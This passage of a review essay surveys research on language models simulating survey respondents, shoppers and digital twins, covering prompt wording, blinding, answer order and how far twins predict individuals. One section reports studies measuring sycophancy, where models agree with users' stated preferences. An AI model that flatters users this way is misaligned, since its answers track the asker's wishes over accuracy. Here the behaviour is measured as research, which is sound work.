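One possible cause is that politically engaged people write much of the political text that models learn from. The candidates in Converse's study had more than twice the public's constraint on domestic issues, so a model trained mostly on such people's writing would learn their more consistent opinions. This has not been tested directly, but it fits the simulated Europeans' exaggerated interest in politics. One test would be to compare simulated respondents with only the politically interested part of a real sample. If the two matched,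 the models would be reproducing the opinions of that group instead of the whole public's.

Training towards coherent answers may also contribute. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared base models with their instruction-trained versions on a 40-question survey of values. Instruction training strengthened the answer patterns tied to particular values on the original questions, but not on versions with fewer clues to the value being measured. This suggests that the training teaches a model to respond consistently to a theme it recognises, although the study did not test links between political issues.

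Earlier answers in a model's context can strongly affect the answers it simulates next. Robinson gave models the answers of nine respondents and asked for a tenth. In one version, the people who trusted parliament also trusted the courts. In another, he rearranged the same ratings so that people who trusted one tended to distrust the other. The correlation between the two ratings among the new simulated people went from 0.985 to −0.647 in Qwen, and from 0.725 to 0.041 in Llama. Some published studies simulate 30 to 50 people in one reply, so their results may partly reflect the first few people the model invented. This can't fully explain the excess consistency, because Suchecki and Florès asked every question separately and still found too few dimensions in the answers.

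### Restoring the structure with real answers

In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study, neither telling the models to avoid typical biases nor showing them complete sets of real answers closed the gap. An ordinary statistical program that copied the spread and correlations of other employees' answers scored 0.82 on their overall measure of similarity, about the same as the best model's 0.81. The same people's real answers scored 0.89.

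Suchecki and Florès cite a comparison by Kumagae and Kaneko in which the models did even worse. Kumagae and Kaneko measured how far each real respondent was from the nearest simulated one across a whole questionnaire. They compared the models with random respondents, whose answers were drawn from the human totals one question at a time, so that any link between answers was due to chance. Under the main settings, these random respondents covered real people better than the respondents simulated by any of the six models.

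*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) proposes training one model on how a population divides on each question and another on individuals' complete sequences of answers, so that the second learns how one person's views combine. The method then weights some of the resulting answer sheets more than others so that the totals for each question match, without changing any individual answer.

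*Matching-LLM* (2024) instead adds answers from past surveys. For the United States, the model alone could be compared with people on 19 of 30 pairs of questions, and it fully matched the human pattern on 15 of them. The other 11 pairs are probably missing because a correlation is undefined when everyone gives the same answer. With past answers added, all 30 pairs could be compared and 23 matched. The past answers alone also matched 23.

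## How the wording of a prompt tells the model what answer is expected

In Robinson's experiment, rearranging nine respondents' answers in the prompt reversed a correlation among the people the model invented next. A price in a prompt can have this kind of effect too, even if the prompt contains no one's answers.

### Shoppers who read the price as a clue

The argument goes back to a paper that Gui and Toubia first circulated in 2023. In the current version, they used GPT-4o mini to estimate how demand for groceries changes with price. They chose a popular product in each of 40 categories, such as a 12-pack of Coca-Cola, and tested it at 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price. The prompt described the model as a customer in a grocery store, stated the product and price, and asked whether it would buy. They ran the prompt 50 times at each price and used the share of "purchase" answers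 as the estimate of demand.

Each prompt showed one price and did not mention an experiment. This follows good practice in human studies, where researchers keep participants unaware of the design (*blind*) so that they don't adjust their behaviour to it.

To find out what else the price was changing, Gui and Toubia left other facts blank and had the model fill them in. When the price was higher, the model filled in a higher price that the customer remembered paying last time, a higher price for a rival brand, and more days until the product expired. An experiment on price should not change any of these.

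The researchers then asked 1,000 Americans the purchase questions. People's demand fell as the price rose, while the model's demand rose and then fell, even when the researchers excluded the odd case of a zero price.

The reason is that a price set by an experimenter and a price observed in a shop answer different questions. Let *u* stand for everything the prompt leaves out, such as the type of shop. An experiment measures:

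P(buy | price set to *d*) = Σ P(buy | *d*, *u*) P(*u*)

Ordinary text mostly describes prices that shops chose for themselves, which gives:

P(buy | price seen to be *d*) = Σ P(buy | *d*, *u*) P(*u* | *d*)

In a made-up example, half of all shops sell a rival drink at $4 and half at $8. Shoppers buy our drink 90% of the time if it costs half as much as the rival, 50% if the prices match and 10% if it costs twice as much. An experimenter who sets our drink's price at random will find that 70% of shoppers buy it at $4 and 30% at $8. But if cheap shops charge $4 for both drinks and expensive shops charge $8 for both, 50% of shoppers buy ours at either price. If a high price also suggests a fresher product, observed demand could even rise with price.

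### Why adding facts only partly helps

Stating the missing facts, such as the simulated customers' age, income and occupation, improved the demand curve but did not correct it. For Coca-Cola, Gui and Toubia also fixed the rival's price at $8.26. The customers then bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and never otherwise, although real shoppers often don't notice the rival's price. Psychologists call this excessive attention to whatever a description mentions *focalism*. It resembles the over-determination that Suchecki and Florès found with survey personas.

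Gui and Toubia tested how the number of personal facts in a prompt affects simulated purchases, using a panel of real people who had answered the same purchase questions and supplied many facts about themselves. With 14 demographic facts in the prompt, the simulated purchase rates differed from the real ones by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points. Adding another 15 traits, including risk aversion and personality, raised it back to 19.3 points. They added the traits in only one order, so the best number of facts might differ with another selection.

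### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia argue that better models won't solve the problem, because if one prompt can stand for two questions with different correct answers, a model that gets one right must get the other wrong. That is true, but a model could still learn that researchers who write such prompts nearly always mean the experimental question.

Gui and Toubia's remedy, which they call *unblinding*, is to reveal the design in the prompt. They tell the model that the researchers drew the price at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know it was drawn at random. Unblinding reduced the error by between 1% and more than 60% across GPT models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. The table shows the average error in purchase rates for GPT-4o mini, in percentage points. The last two rows are for versions that they trained on people's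 answers about other types of product.

| Version of the model | Tested with the blind prompt | Tested with the design revealed |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| Trained with the blind prompt | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Trained with the design revealed | 13.0 | 11.3 |

The released model with the blind prompt did worse than always answering 50%, which could never be wrong by more than 50 points. Revealing the design helped, but training on real answers helped far more. Unblinding helped more when Gui and Toubia mixed irrelevant Amazon shopping records into the training data. The error was then 23.3 points with blind prompts throughout and 12.0 with unblinded ones.

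In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) repeated the demand task with four models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Specifying the experimental design was enough to align the simulated choices with people's. In two more complex games, where players had to interpret one another's behaviour, the models also needed guidance on how to reason.

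Gui and Toubia's unblinded prompt changes the model's role as well as the information it receives. The blind prompt tells the model that it is a customer, while the unblinded one tells it that it is "an expert in predicting customer behavior", so their comparison can't show how much each change contributed to the difference in results. The role may matter a good deal, since Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models are better at stating how a group would answer than at answering as its members. The change of role doesn't hurt a shop that wants a sales forecast, but someone who wants to hear how a person would explain a choice no longer has a simulated respondent to ask.

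A model told that the price is random can also guess that the study is about price sensitivity, and the standard result in economics is that demand falls as price rises. Gui and Toubia could check their results product by product against real purchase rates. Without human data, a researcher could not tell whether the model was simulating buyers well or just repeating the law of demand.

### Can models guess what a study is for?

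*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) gives nearly the opposite advice. The acronym stands for six requirements for simulations of human society. The U is for unawareness, which requires that simulated people not know what the study is testing. The researchers examined 576 studies from 350 papers to see how often published work meets these requirements. In these studies, groups of simulated people bargain, argue, spread rumours or make friends.

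Six leading models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, were given each study's instructions and asked what the study was simulating and what result to expect. Three models judged the replies. The guesses were right in 65.2% of cases, ranging from about 95% for games about dividing money to about 8% for simulations of crowd movement.

In a pilot with older models such as GPT-4o, the figure was 50.8%. The researchers conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable, but the pilot covered a different set of 39 papers, which may account for some of the increase. A model that can guess a study's purpose when asked also won't necessarily act on that guess while playing a role.

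To test whether a prompt's wording tells the model what answer is expected, researchers reran five studies that had used models to simulate people. One concerned the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that people avoid having friends who are enemies of each other. In the original version, each simulated person saw a list of who liked whom, then said whether their new opinion of someone would be positive or negative. In the new version, they had to work out the relationships from conversation. The share of balanced groups of three, meaning those that fit the theory, fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. Switching to conversation made little difference by itself, while concealing the theory lowered the share by 26 points.

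In the original version, the models mentioned Heider's theory in their reasoning. In the new version, a simulated person whose two friends disliked each other typically remarked on the dislike and kept both friends.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the clue to the theory, because concealing the relationships also removes other information. The original result was also weak evidence of a tendency toward balance. If every relationship is mutual, five of the eight possible patterns among three people count as balanced, so deciding each relationship by coin toss would produce balance 62.5% of the time.

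Another of the five studies had instructed its simulated people to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe whatever fits one's existing views. Deleting that instruction cut the share who believed a fake news story from 56.1% to 32.8%. The six models judged that 50.6% of all the instructions steered behaviour in a similar way, but they agreed only moderately with human judges and often flagged ordinary personality descriptions as steering. Removing the steering did not always change the outcome. In a simulation of how friendship networks grow, a few people still ended up with very many friends.

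### Remembering a famous result or performing it on request

A model might produce a well-known effect because it remembers the result or because the prompt shows what the asker wants to see. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate these explanations using classic psychology experiments. One was Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which people judged the length of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants followed the actors about 37% of the time.

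Bose varied whether the prompt named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and whether the content was the textbook version or an invented equivalent, such as matching strings of symbols instead of lines. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with no persona. In each row, 0 means no effect.

| Effect | People | Textbook content, unnamed | Textbook content, named | Invented content, unnamed | Invented content, named |
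|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: following a wrong majority | 37 | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 39.2 |
| Framing: preferring a sure outcome more when the options describe gains than when they describe losses | 50 | 2.0 | 61.9 | 1.9 | 78.7 |
| Anchoring: moving an estimate towards a number mentioned earlier | 49 | 0 | 0 | 95.1 | 101.0 |
| Sunk cost: continuing a failing project because of money already spent | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

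If a model is recalling a particular result, the effect should fade when the content is new, but if it is complying with the asker, the effect should appear on any content once the prompt names the experiment. The framing effect fits compliance, since it appeared only when the prompt named the experiment and was larger on invented content. Similarly, gpt-oss-120B conformed only when the prompt named the experiment, and it sometimes stated the correct answer before giving the group's answer.

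Llama 3.3 70B behaved more as if it remembered the result. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony, Llama conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials and 3.8% of invented ones. gpt-oss-120B conformed in 96.7% of textbook trials and 85.8% of invented ones. Such memory could explain why a digital twin reproduces famous effects but misses new ones.

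Neither explanation fits anchoring. The earlier number had no effect on the model's answer when the model could already answer the question, but otherwise the model copied it almost exactly. Bose points out that copying may be sensible when the quantity is invented and the model has nothing else to go on.

Naming a conformity experiment in the prompt comes close to asking the model to conform. A better test would give a task the wrong name and see whether the model followed the name or the task, but Bose has not run it. Four of the five completed experiments used only gpt-oss-120B, and the framing results come from just two scenarios, one from a textbook and one invented. The firmest finding is that none of the three models conformed in more than 1% of trials when the prompt didn't name the experiment. Earlier reports of conformity in simulated people may therefore be partly due to their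 prompts.

### Agreeing with the person who asks

Chatbots tend to agree with the user, a familiar fault called *sycophancy*. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) measured it in 106 models with 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The models had to answer yes or no about each option, so any preference between the two cancelled out.

The models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time on average. They said yes 41% of the time to "Luna is the better choice, right?" and 68% of the time to the same sentence ending in "maybe?". When the user first said "I've settled on Luna", agreement was 24 points higher than for the plain question, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

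Newer models tend to resist "right?" when it is added to a question. Adding it made GPT-3.5 Turbo agree 4 points more often and GPT-6.1 Sol agree 28 points less often. But the models that resisted "right?" still agreed when the user stated a preference, so they may have learned to resist only that wording. A researcher who tests a model with one such phrase could wrongly conclude that leading questions don't affect it.

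Parikh also tested models at successive stages of four open training pipelines. The base models showed no gap between "maybe?" and "right?", but every finished model did, which makes the gap part of the assistant's default behavior.

None of these models had a persona. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) also tested an ordinary assistant without one, which agreed with users' stated views on philosophy, language technology and politics 71.7–79.9% of the time.

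Giving a model a persona can make it less likely to agree with a user's opinion. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small models 275 personas and thousands of opinions followed by questions such as "Don't you agree?". In nine of the models, more agreeable personas agreed more. In nine, the average persona agreed less than the same model did without one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the agreement score fell from 0.36 without a persona to an average of 0.05 with one. A program scored the replies by looking for key words and patterns, so it may have missed agreement that a persona expressed in an unusual way.

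An agreeable persona may be accurate when it agrees more, because agreeable people tend to avoid arguments. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) raises a related problem with tests in which users describe themselves, because a model that adapts its answer to the user may be personalising it properly. To tell sycophancy from accurate simulation, researchers would have to ask real people with the same traits the same leading questions, which neither Parikh nor Shah and colleagues did.

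### Words, order and answer options

The wording of a question can influence a simulated answer even when the asker doesn't want a particular one. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, had Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Korean model EXAONE each answer a national media survey as about 8,000 invented Koreans. One question asked about using a "short-form OTT service". In Korea, OTT suggests paid streaming such as Netflix. Among Gemini's simulated YouTube users, 42.5% said they watched short videos, compared with 73.1% of real YouTube users in the same survey.

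Kim and Cho then removed "OTT" and named YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok instead. Among 1,144 personas, reported use rose from 31.6% to 76.8% for Gemini and from 52.9% to 81.3% for EXAONE. They did not test the new wording on real people, who might also have reported more use. Still, most real respondents evidently used their own habits to make sense of the awkward question, while the simulated ones had little to rely on except its wording.

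The order of the questions also affected the answers. In the original order, the short-video question came straight after those on streaming and YouTube. When Kim and Cho shuffled all 36 questions for each persona, Gemini's figure for short videos rose from 33.4% to 60.1%. Shuffling changed the answers of up to 32% of personas on a single question, compared with at most 14% when the researchers repeated the original order.

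Answer options can also influence a model's answer. In a test reported in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, reversing the order of the options moved a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Options can also contain an assumption. For example, making a simulated person say whether their opinion of someone is positive or negative assumes that they aren't indifferent.

There may be no neutral way to word a prompt. When Parikh's plain question mentioned both names, the models answered yes 31% of the time, but when it asked "Should I go with Luna?" they answered yes 71% of the time. The wording of the person's description can sway the answer in the same way, particularly if relatives have supplied it for someone who can't describe themselves.

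### Where the comparison with human participants fails

People also guess what experiments are about. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1959 study by the psychologist Martin Orne in which the expected effect appeared only among participants who could state the hypothesis. Simulated respondents differ from real ones in several ways, although this shared tendency could make them seem no worse.

A woman who guesses that a survey is about price sensitivity may exaggerate her thrift, but her guess doesn't change what she paid for cola last week. A simulated woman has no fixed past, so the wording of the prompt can change what the model assumes she paid. Blinding therefore protects an experiment on people but can confound one on simulated people.

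Models and people also react differently to how a question is worded. *Probable but Not Valid* cites work in which models changed their answers after rewordings that made no difference to people, but did not show some typical human tendencies, such as agreeing with survey statements. A model that responds to leading questions may therefore not respond as people do.

Human participants differ in what answer they think is expected and in whether they try to give it, so some of their errors cancel out. Simulated respondents usually share one model, so a misleading word is likely to push most of them the same way. Kim and Cho ran the full EXAONE panel three times, and the average error was between 13.7 and 13.8 percentage points each time. Adding more simulated people would have made the result more stable but not more accurate.

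Orne could compare the participants who had guessed the hypothesis with those who hadn't. A researcher who questions copies of one model has no such comparison group, because all the copies were trained on the same text. The researcher can instead vary the wording, the order and the familiarity of the content, and discard any result that depends on them.

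## Digital twins of individuals tested in 19 new studies

Gui and Toubia's simulated shoppers had no fixed past, so a price in the prompt could change what they remembered paying. A digital twin's prompt contains a real person's answers or life story, which fixes part of its past. If simulated people fail mainly because the model has too little information about them, twins should do much better.

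### The case for twins

The best evidence that they do comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). As mentioned earlier, each twin's prompt contained a two-hour interview with one of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, with questions on topics from the person's life story to race and policing. Each twin then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, and the participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

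The twins chose the person's exact answer 68.9% of the time. People repeated their own answers 81.3% of the time, so the twins were 85% as accurate as the people were. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71%.

For the latest version of the paper, Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5. They also removed 27 questions that closely resembled parts of the interview, so that a twin could not just repeat an answer. The interview twins were right 69.4% of the time, compared with 60.4% for twins with only demographic facts and 72.8% for twins that also had the person's answers to other survey questions. People matched their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the interview twins' accuracy is now about 87% of people's own consistency. The ratio of 0.83 that Kinzinger and Hartmann cite comes from another version. The far more capable model made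 little difference to the interview twins, although the change of questions makes this a rough comparison.

The 2024 results were weaker in games played for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. There, interviews made the twins no more accurate than demographic facts did. The twins and the participants replicated the same four of five psychology experiments, and their effect sizes correlated at 0.98. But one effect was more than ten times as large as any other, and it largely determines that correlation. The twins' effects were also 1.3 to 9 times as large as the participants'. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

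### Nineteen new studies

Outsiders can't easily check these results, because the interviews are private. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from a public data set instead. Its participants had each spent almost two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. The Columbia University team invited them back for 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy and hiring to luxury goods and fake news, and 1,784 people took part. The team put the same questions to each person's twin, which was GPT-4.1 with all of that person's earlier answers in the prompt. They had registered 164 outcomes in advance.

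To score accuracy, the team divided the average gap between the twin's and the person's answers by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. For each outcome, the team also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and people's.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
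|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers already score 0.629, so an accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds. The difference between the full twins and the demographic ones is small enough to be chance. The correlation did improve, but 0.197 means that the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation among people. (The correlation isn't zero for a model that knew nothing because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question.)

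The twins' average answer to a question typically differed from people's average answer by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculated that a researcher could get about as close by asking ten people.

Changing the model did not help much. The best setup, GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, reached a correlation of 0.232, and GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. Replacing the full record with a summary a tenth as long gave about the same results.

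### Ranking people without getting their answers right

Correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate how little control they feel they have, one at 2 out of 7 and the other at 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, which is 1 point off each time. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which is still 1 point off each time but puts the two people in the right order. In the study's real data on this question, correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

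In this example, someone can use the full twins to find the customers most likely to buy. To find out what one person feels, they would also need to know that every twin is 1 point too high, which they could learn only from real answers.

Spread matters too. Suppose the twins' answers are right on average. Their squared error, as a multiple of the variance of people's answers, is then:

error = 1 + *s*² − 2*rs*

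Here *r* is the correlation, and *s* is the spread of the twins' answers divided by the spread of people's. Giving everyone the average answer makes *s* zero and the error 1. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalysed the Columbia data and found a median *s* of 0.63. With the best correlation of 0.23, the error is 1.11, so the twins do worse than the average answer. To beat it, they would need an *s* below 0.46, but they already vary too little to resemble a real population. If they varied as much as people do, they would need a correlation above 0.5 to beat the average, so with a correlation this weak, the same twins can't both predict people's answers well and vary realistically.

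Ahn and colleagues ran this comparison on four public data sets, including the Columbia one. In each, other people's average answer was closer to a person's own answer than the model's prediction was, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. This is a hard test for twins because the average requires real answers to the question, while twins are attractive mainly because they can answer questions nobody has been asked.

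Peng and colleagues made a fairer comparison with XGBoost, a standard statistical learning program, which they trained separately for each question on other people's answers. The program needed answers from about 180 people to rank participants as well as the twins did, and from about 75 to match the twins' accuracy. Twins therefore have some value when no one has yet answered a question. Even when trained on 650 people, the program's predictions had a correlation below 0.29 with participants' actual answers, which suggests that the 500 earlier answers hold little information about the new ones.

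### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations than the Columbia team. One reason is that Park's team correlated each person's answers with their twin's across all the questions, while the Columbia team took one question at a time and correlated people's answers with their twins' across all the people. In the made-up example below, three people rate from 1 to 7 how willing they are to do three things, and every twin gives the average answer.

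| | Wear a seat belt | Try a new food | Skydive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Cora | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Every twin | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Each person's answers to the three questions correlate with their twin's at 0.96 or more, because almost everybody prefers seat belts to skydiving. Accuracy is 0.89. But the twins are identical, so we can't use them to tell how Ann differs from Cora, and the Columbia team would score every question as 0.

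Dividing by people's own consistency doesn't remove this problem. Ahn and colleagues found that in an earlier test by Toubia and colleagues, which used twins from the same public data set, the average answer was 92.6% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. The twins were 89.0% as accurate. A figure like Park's 85% therefore isn't enough to show that a twin captures anything specific to its person. The gap of nine percentage points between Park's interview twins and demographic twins is stronger evidence.

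The two teams probably disagree partly because they set different tasks. Park's interview and the General Social Survey both cover race and social issues, whereas few of the 500 earlier answers in the Columbia data had much to do with digital certificates for handbags. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, twins captured far more of what was particular to each person on ten questions about policy support (13.4% of the variation) than on the other questions (0.4%).

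Inconsistency in people's answers does not explain the low figure of 0.4%. Ahn and colleagues used questions that the same people had answered twice, about four weeks apart, to separate lasting differences from noise. About 61% of the variation around the average answer was stable. Only 6 points of that came from some people generally giving higher or lower answers than others, and the remaining 55 were specific to the question, as when someone is unusually keen on cycling and unusually wary of dentists. The model recovered about a tenth of this, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. Much of what distinguishes a person's answers is therefore stable but hard to predict from their other answers.

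*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same weakness when models predicted people's personality scores from their writing. Many models had a low average error because their predictions stayed close to the population average. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

### Too little individuality, or too much demography?

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions: too little individuation, stereotyping, better accuracy for some groups than others, ideological bias and excessive rationality.

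The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. For instance, nearly every twin said that their father had finished only high school. When Peng and colleagues put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were closer to those of the same model with no persona (0.175 away on average) than to those of the people they represented (0.252 away).

The evidence on stereotyping is weaker than it looks. The full twins were only 0.132 away from the demographic twins, and Peng and colleagues conclude that the full twins relied heavily on demographics instead of the hundreds of other facts. But the same model produced both sets of answers, so any habits it has will make them more alike, and the full twins' prompts also contained the 14 demographic facts.

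Even the best possible forecaster would fail this test without stereotyping anyone. If a person's earlier answers explain only about 8% of the variation in new ones, as XGBoost's correlation of 0.29 implies, the best forecast from those answers will typically miss the person's actual answer by 0.96 standard deviations. It will differ from the best demographic forecast by at most 0.29, so it will be much closer to that forecast than to the person's answer.

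A better test is to compare how strongly a trait predicts answers among twins and among people, which is how Suchecki and Florès measured over-determination. One of the 19 studies made a similar comparison. Conservatives supported government regulation of surcharges less than liberals did, and the twins exaggerated this link. A cleaner test of the full twins would keep a woman's 500 answers, change only her demographic facts and measure how far her twin's answers moved.

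The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues suggest that such people may be better represented in the model's training text. A simpler possible explanation for political moderates is that they choose answers near the middle of the scale, as twins that avoid extremes also tend to do. Interviews may reduce these differences in accuracy. In Park and colleagues' 2024 results, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 12.4 percentage points with demographic facts and 7.9 with interviews.

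### The assistant behind the twin

The ideological bias and excessive rationality look like the model's default assistant persona, since many of the twins' errors made them answer more like a well-informed, considerate chatbot.

The twins tended to give socially approved answers. They were more likely than the people they modeled to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. When they judged employers, they gave more weight to sustainability and work-life balance and less to prestige. They also reported using platforms such as Netflix and TikTok less. Real participants thought worse of people who donated to both political parties, especially when the motive seemed selfish, while the twins judged these donors less harshly and sometimes approved. Across the 164 outcomes, the correlation between twins and people was lower on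 questions where one answer was clearly more socially approved.

The twins also trusted technology more than people did. They objected less to employers using algorithms to choose staff, and saw targeted online advertising as less of an invasion of privacy. They ranked advertising practices from least to most intrusive much as people did, but a twin's answers barely predicted how strongly its own person felt. Peng and colleagues also count the twins' low screen time as a sign of trust in technology, although it seems more like a respectable answer. However, the twins wanted more control over recommendation algorithms than people did, which suggests less trust.

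The twins' answers also showed too much knowledge. They were far more accurate than people's answers to factual questions about fees and surcharges, and reflected a better understanding of how recommendation algorithms work. The twins were more likely to report changing what they watched or clicked on to influence later recommendations. Their choices of which news stories to share depended on whether the source was trustworthy, while people treated reliable and unreliable sources about the same.

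The twins also reasoned better than the people they represented. On questions about handling numbers at work, they chose the textbook answer much more often than people did. People showed the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior version of an option makes the original more popular, but the twins did not. The twins could still show a famous effect when the real participants did not, such as the tendency to stick with the default choice on organ donation, probably because the model recalled published results.

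The twins were too rational even though they had the person's results on dozens of reasoning tests and the prompt told the model to take account of "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases". The prompt began by telling the model that it was an AI assistant, which may have made the problem worse. Richer information about the person doesn't seem to solve it either. In Park and colleagues' latest version, interviews and surveys reduced several distortions, but the twins remained too rational in the money games.

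These results don't prove that assistant training is the cause. The "base model" that Peng and colleagues compare their twins with is the finished GPT-4.1 with no persona, so they can't separate the effects of pre-training and post-training. They mention training text, human feedback and hidden instructions as possible sources.

Evidence from open models indicates that post-training probably causes at least part of the problem. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models give less varied answers than their base versions, as did *The Alignment Tax*. Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe Psych-201, a 2026 benchmark by Binz and colleagues, which found that post-training made models from several families behave less like people. Giving a chat model a persona did not improve its predictions about individuals.

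The assistant default doesn't explain everything. The Columbia team tested whether training models to be obedient makes twins more sensitive than people to a survey's instructions. They asked participants to consider an opposing view, or to imagine themselves in various situations, some of them absurd. The twins' answers changed less than people's did.

Digital twins can come closer to the variety of human answers while getting worse at predicting individuals. When Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 further on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, according to Ahn and colleagues. But the share of the variation that it captured in individuals' question-specific answers fell from 4.3% to 1.7%, and its average answers matched people's less well.

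### Twins from data that already exist

Many companies have years of survey answers on file, but few can interview every customer for two hours. Kinzinger and Hartmann used their German household panel to test whether such answers are enough to simulate individuals. They had three open models answer as 500 of the panel's members, using 183 questions that were kept out of the prompts. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation, calculated per question as in the Columbia team's work, was 0.590.

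That is three times the Columbia figure, probably because the questions were different. The panel asks about work, family, household equipment and how people spend their time, and answers on these subjects are closely related. Someone whose record mentions retirement, for example, is unlikely to report a forty-hour week. Many questions were also easy, since Kinzinger and Hartmann found that a model with no persona often got them right by giving the most common answer. Their result is encouraging for a company that wants to fill gaps in its records, but it is weaker evidence that a twin could predict reactions to something the panel never covered.

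Every model was more accurate when given all of a person's available answers with the original questions than when given a written summary of the person. Letting the models reason before answering improved their ranking of people but not their accuracy.

### Whether a fixed profile can ever be enough

A twin's profile is the same in every setting, but people behave differently with colleagues than with friends. Harry and Feng (2026) argue in *Personas Are Not People* that no amount of detail in the profile can fix this. In one of their examples, a city tests the wording of a flood alert on simulated residents. A real resident might ignore a text message from the city but leave at once when a neighbour knocks. The profile predicts that every alert will fail if it includes "distrusts authorities", and that every alert will work if it doesn't.

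Their proof has four steps:

1. Take a person's behaviour in a situation, and subtract the person's usual level and the usual effect of the situation. What remains is this person's particular reaction to this situation.
2. Split that reaction into a part shared by people of the same type, such as those who distrust institutions, and a part peculiar to the individual, Δ.
3. A model with a fixed profile can only work from the profile, the situation and random noise, however large the model is.
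4. Assume that the profile contains no information about Δ beyond the person's type and demographics, and that the situations people end up in don't reveal any either. The model's output then can't be correlated with Δ.

Harry and Feng also give a version for when the assumptions hold only roughly:

|Cov(model's reaction, Δ)| ≤ 4*M*² √((ε₁ + ε₂) / 2)

*M* is the largest size a reaction can have, ε₁ is the amount of information about Δ that leaks into the profile, and ε₂ is the amount that leaks through the situation. The limit is loose, and because the covariance can't exceed *M*² anyway, it adds no constraint once ε₁ + ε₂ reaches about 0.18 bits, less than a fifth of the information in a coin toss.

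The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about the profile. If a profile contains nothing about how a particular person reacts to particular situations, no model can recover that information from it. A short list of demographic facts may well lack this information, but a two-hour interview could include it, because the resident could have told the interviewer that she ignores official texts but listens to her neighbours. That statement is fixed, yet it describes behaviour that depends on the situation. Harry and Feng accept that a profile drawn from someone's own behaviour in different situations would break the assumption, which leaves little support for their broader claim that richer profiles can't solve the problem.

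The proposed alternative also works from stored facts and the situation, storing a set of identities for each person, such as parent or employee, and picking one that fits. If the list of identities contains anything specific to the person, a researcher could put the same list in an ordinary profile.

They tested both designs with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,667 Reddit users, each of whom had written three posts in different forums. Stable differences between people accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the real users' personality scores, compared with 91% for fixed profiles and 29% for the alternative design. With fixed profiles, each simulated person therefore behaved almost identically everywhere. Neither design did well at matching individuals' own reactions, which is what the proof concerns. The correlation was 0.026 for fixed profiles and 0.004 for the alternative, both too small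 to distinguish with this test.

Ahn and colleagues' twins recovered about a tenth of people's question-specific differences, so profiles made from someone's own answers carry some information about these differences, although part of it may be shared by people of the same type.

Harry and Feng's other test used a published study of 829 Black Americans, in which trust in the healthcare system affected how people responded to advertisements for a clinical trial. The study had six results on how trust changed the response to an advertisement about blood pressure. Simulated people with fixed profiles matched the direction of five. When the researchers added one neutral sentence about the advertisement's theme to the prompt, the simulated people matched none.

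## Models of Daniel Dennett and of writers from the past

Survey answers or a two-hour interview give a digital twin little information about a person compared with what a professional writer leaves behind. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who died in 2024, published millions of words on subjects such as consciousness, free will and religion. In 2022 a group of philosophers used them to train a model to answer as him. Dennett was still alive, so they could ask him and the model the same questions.

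### One real answer among five

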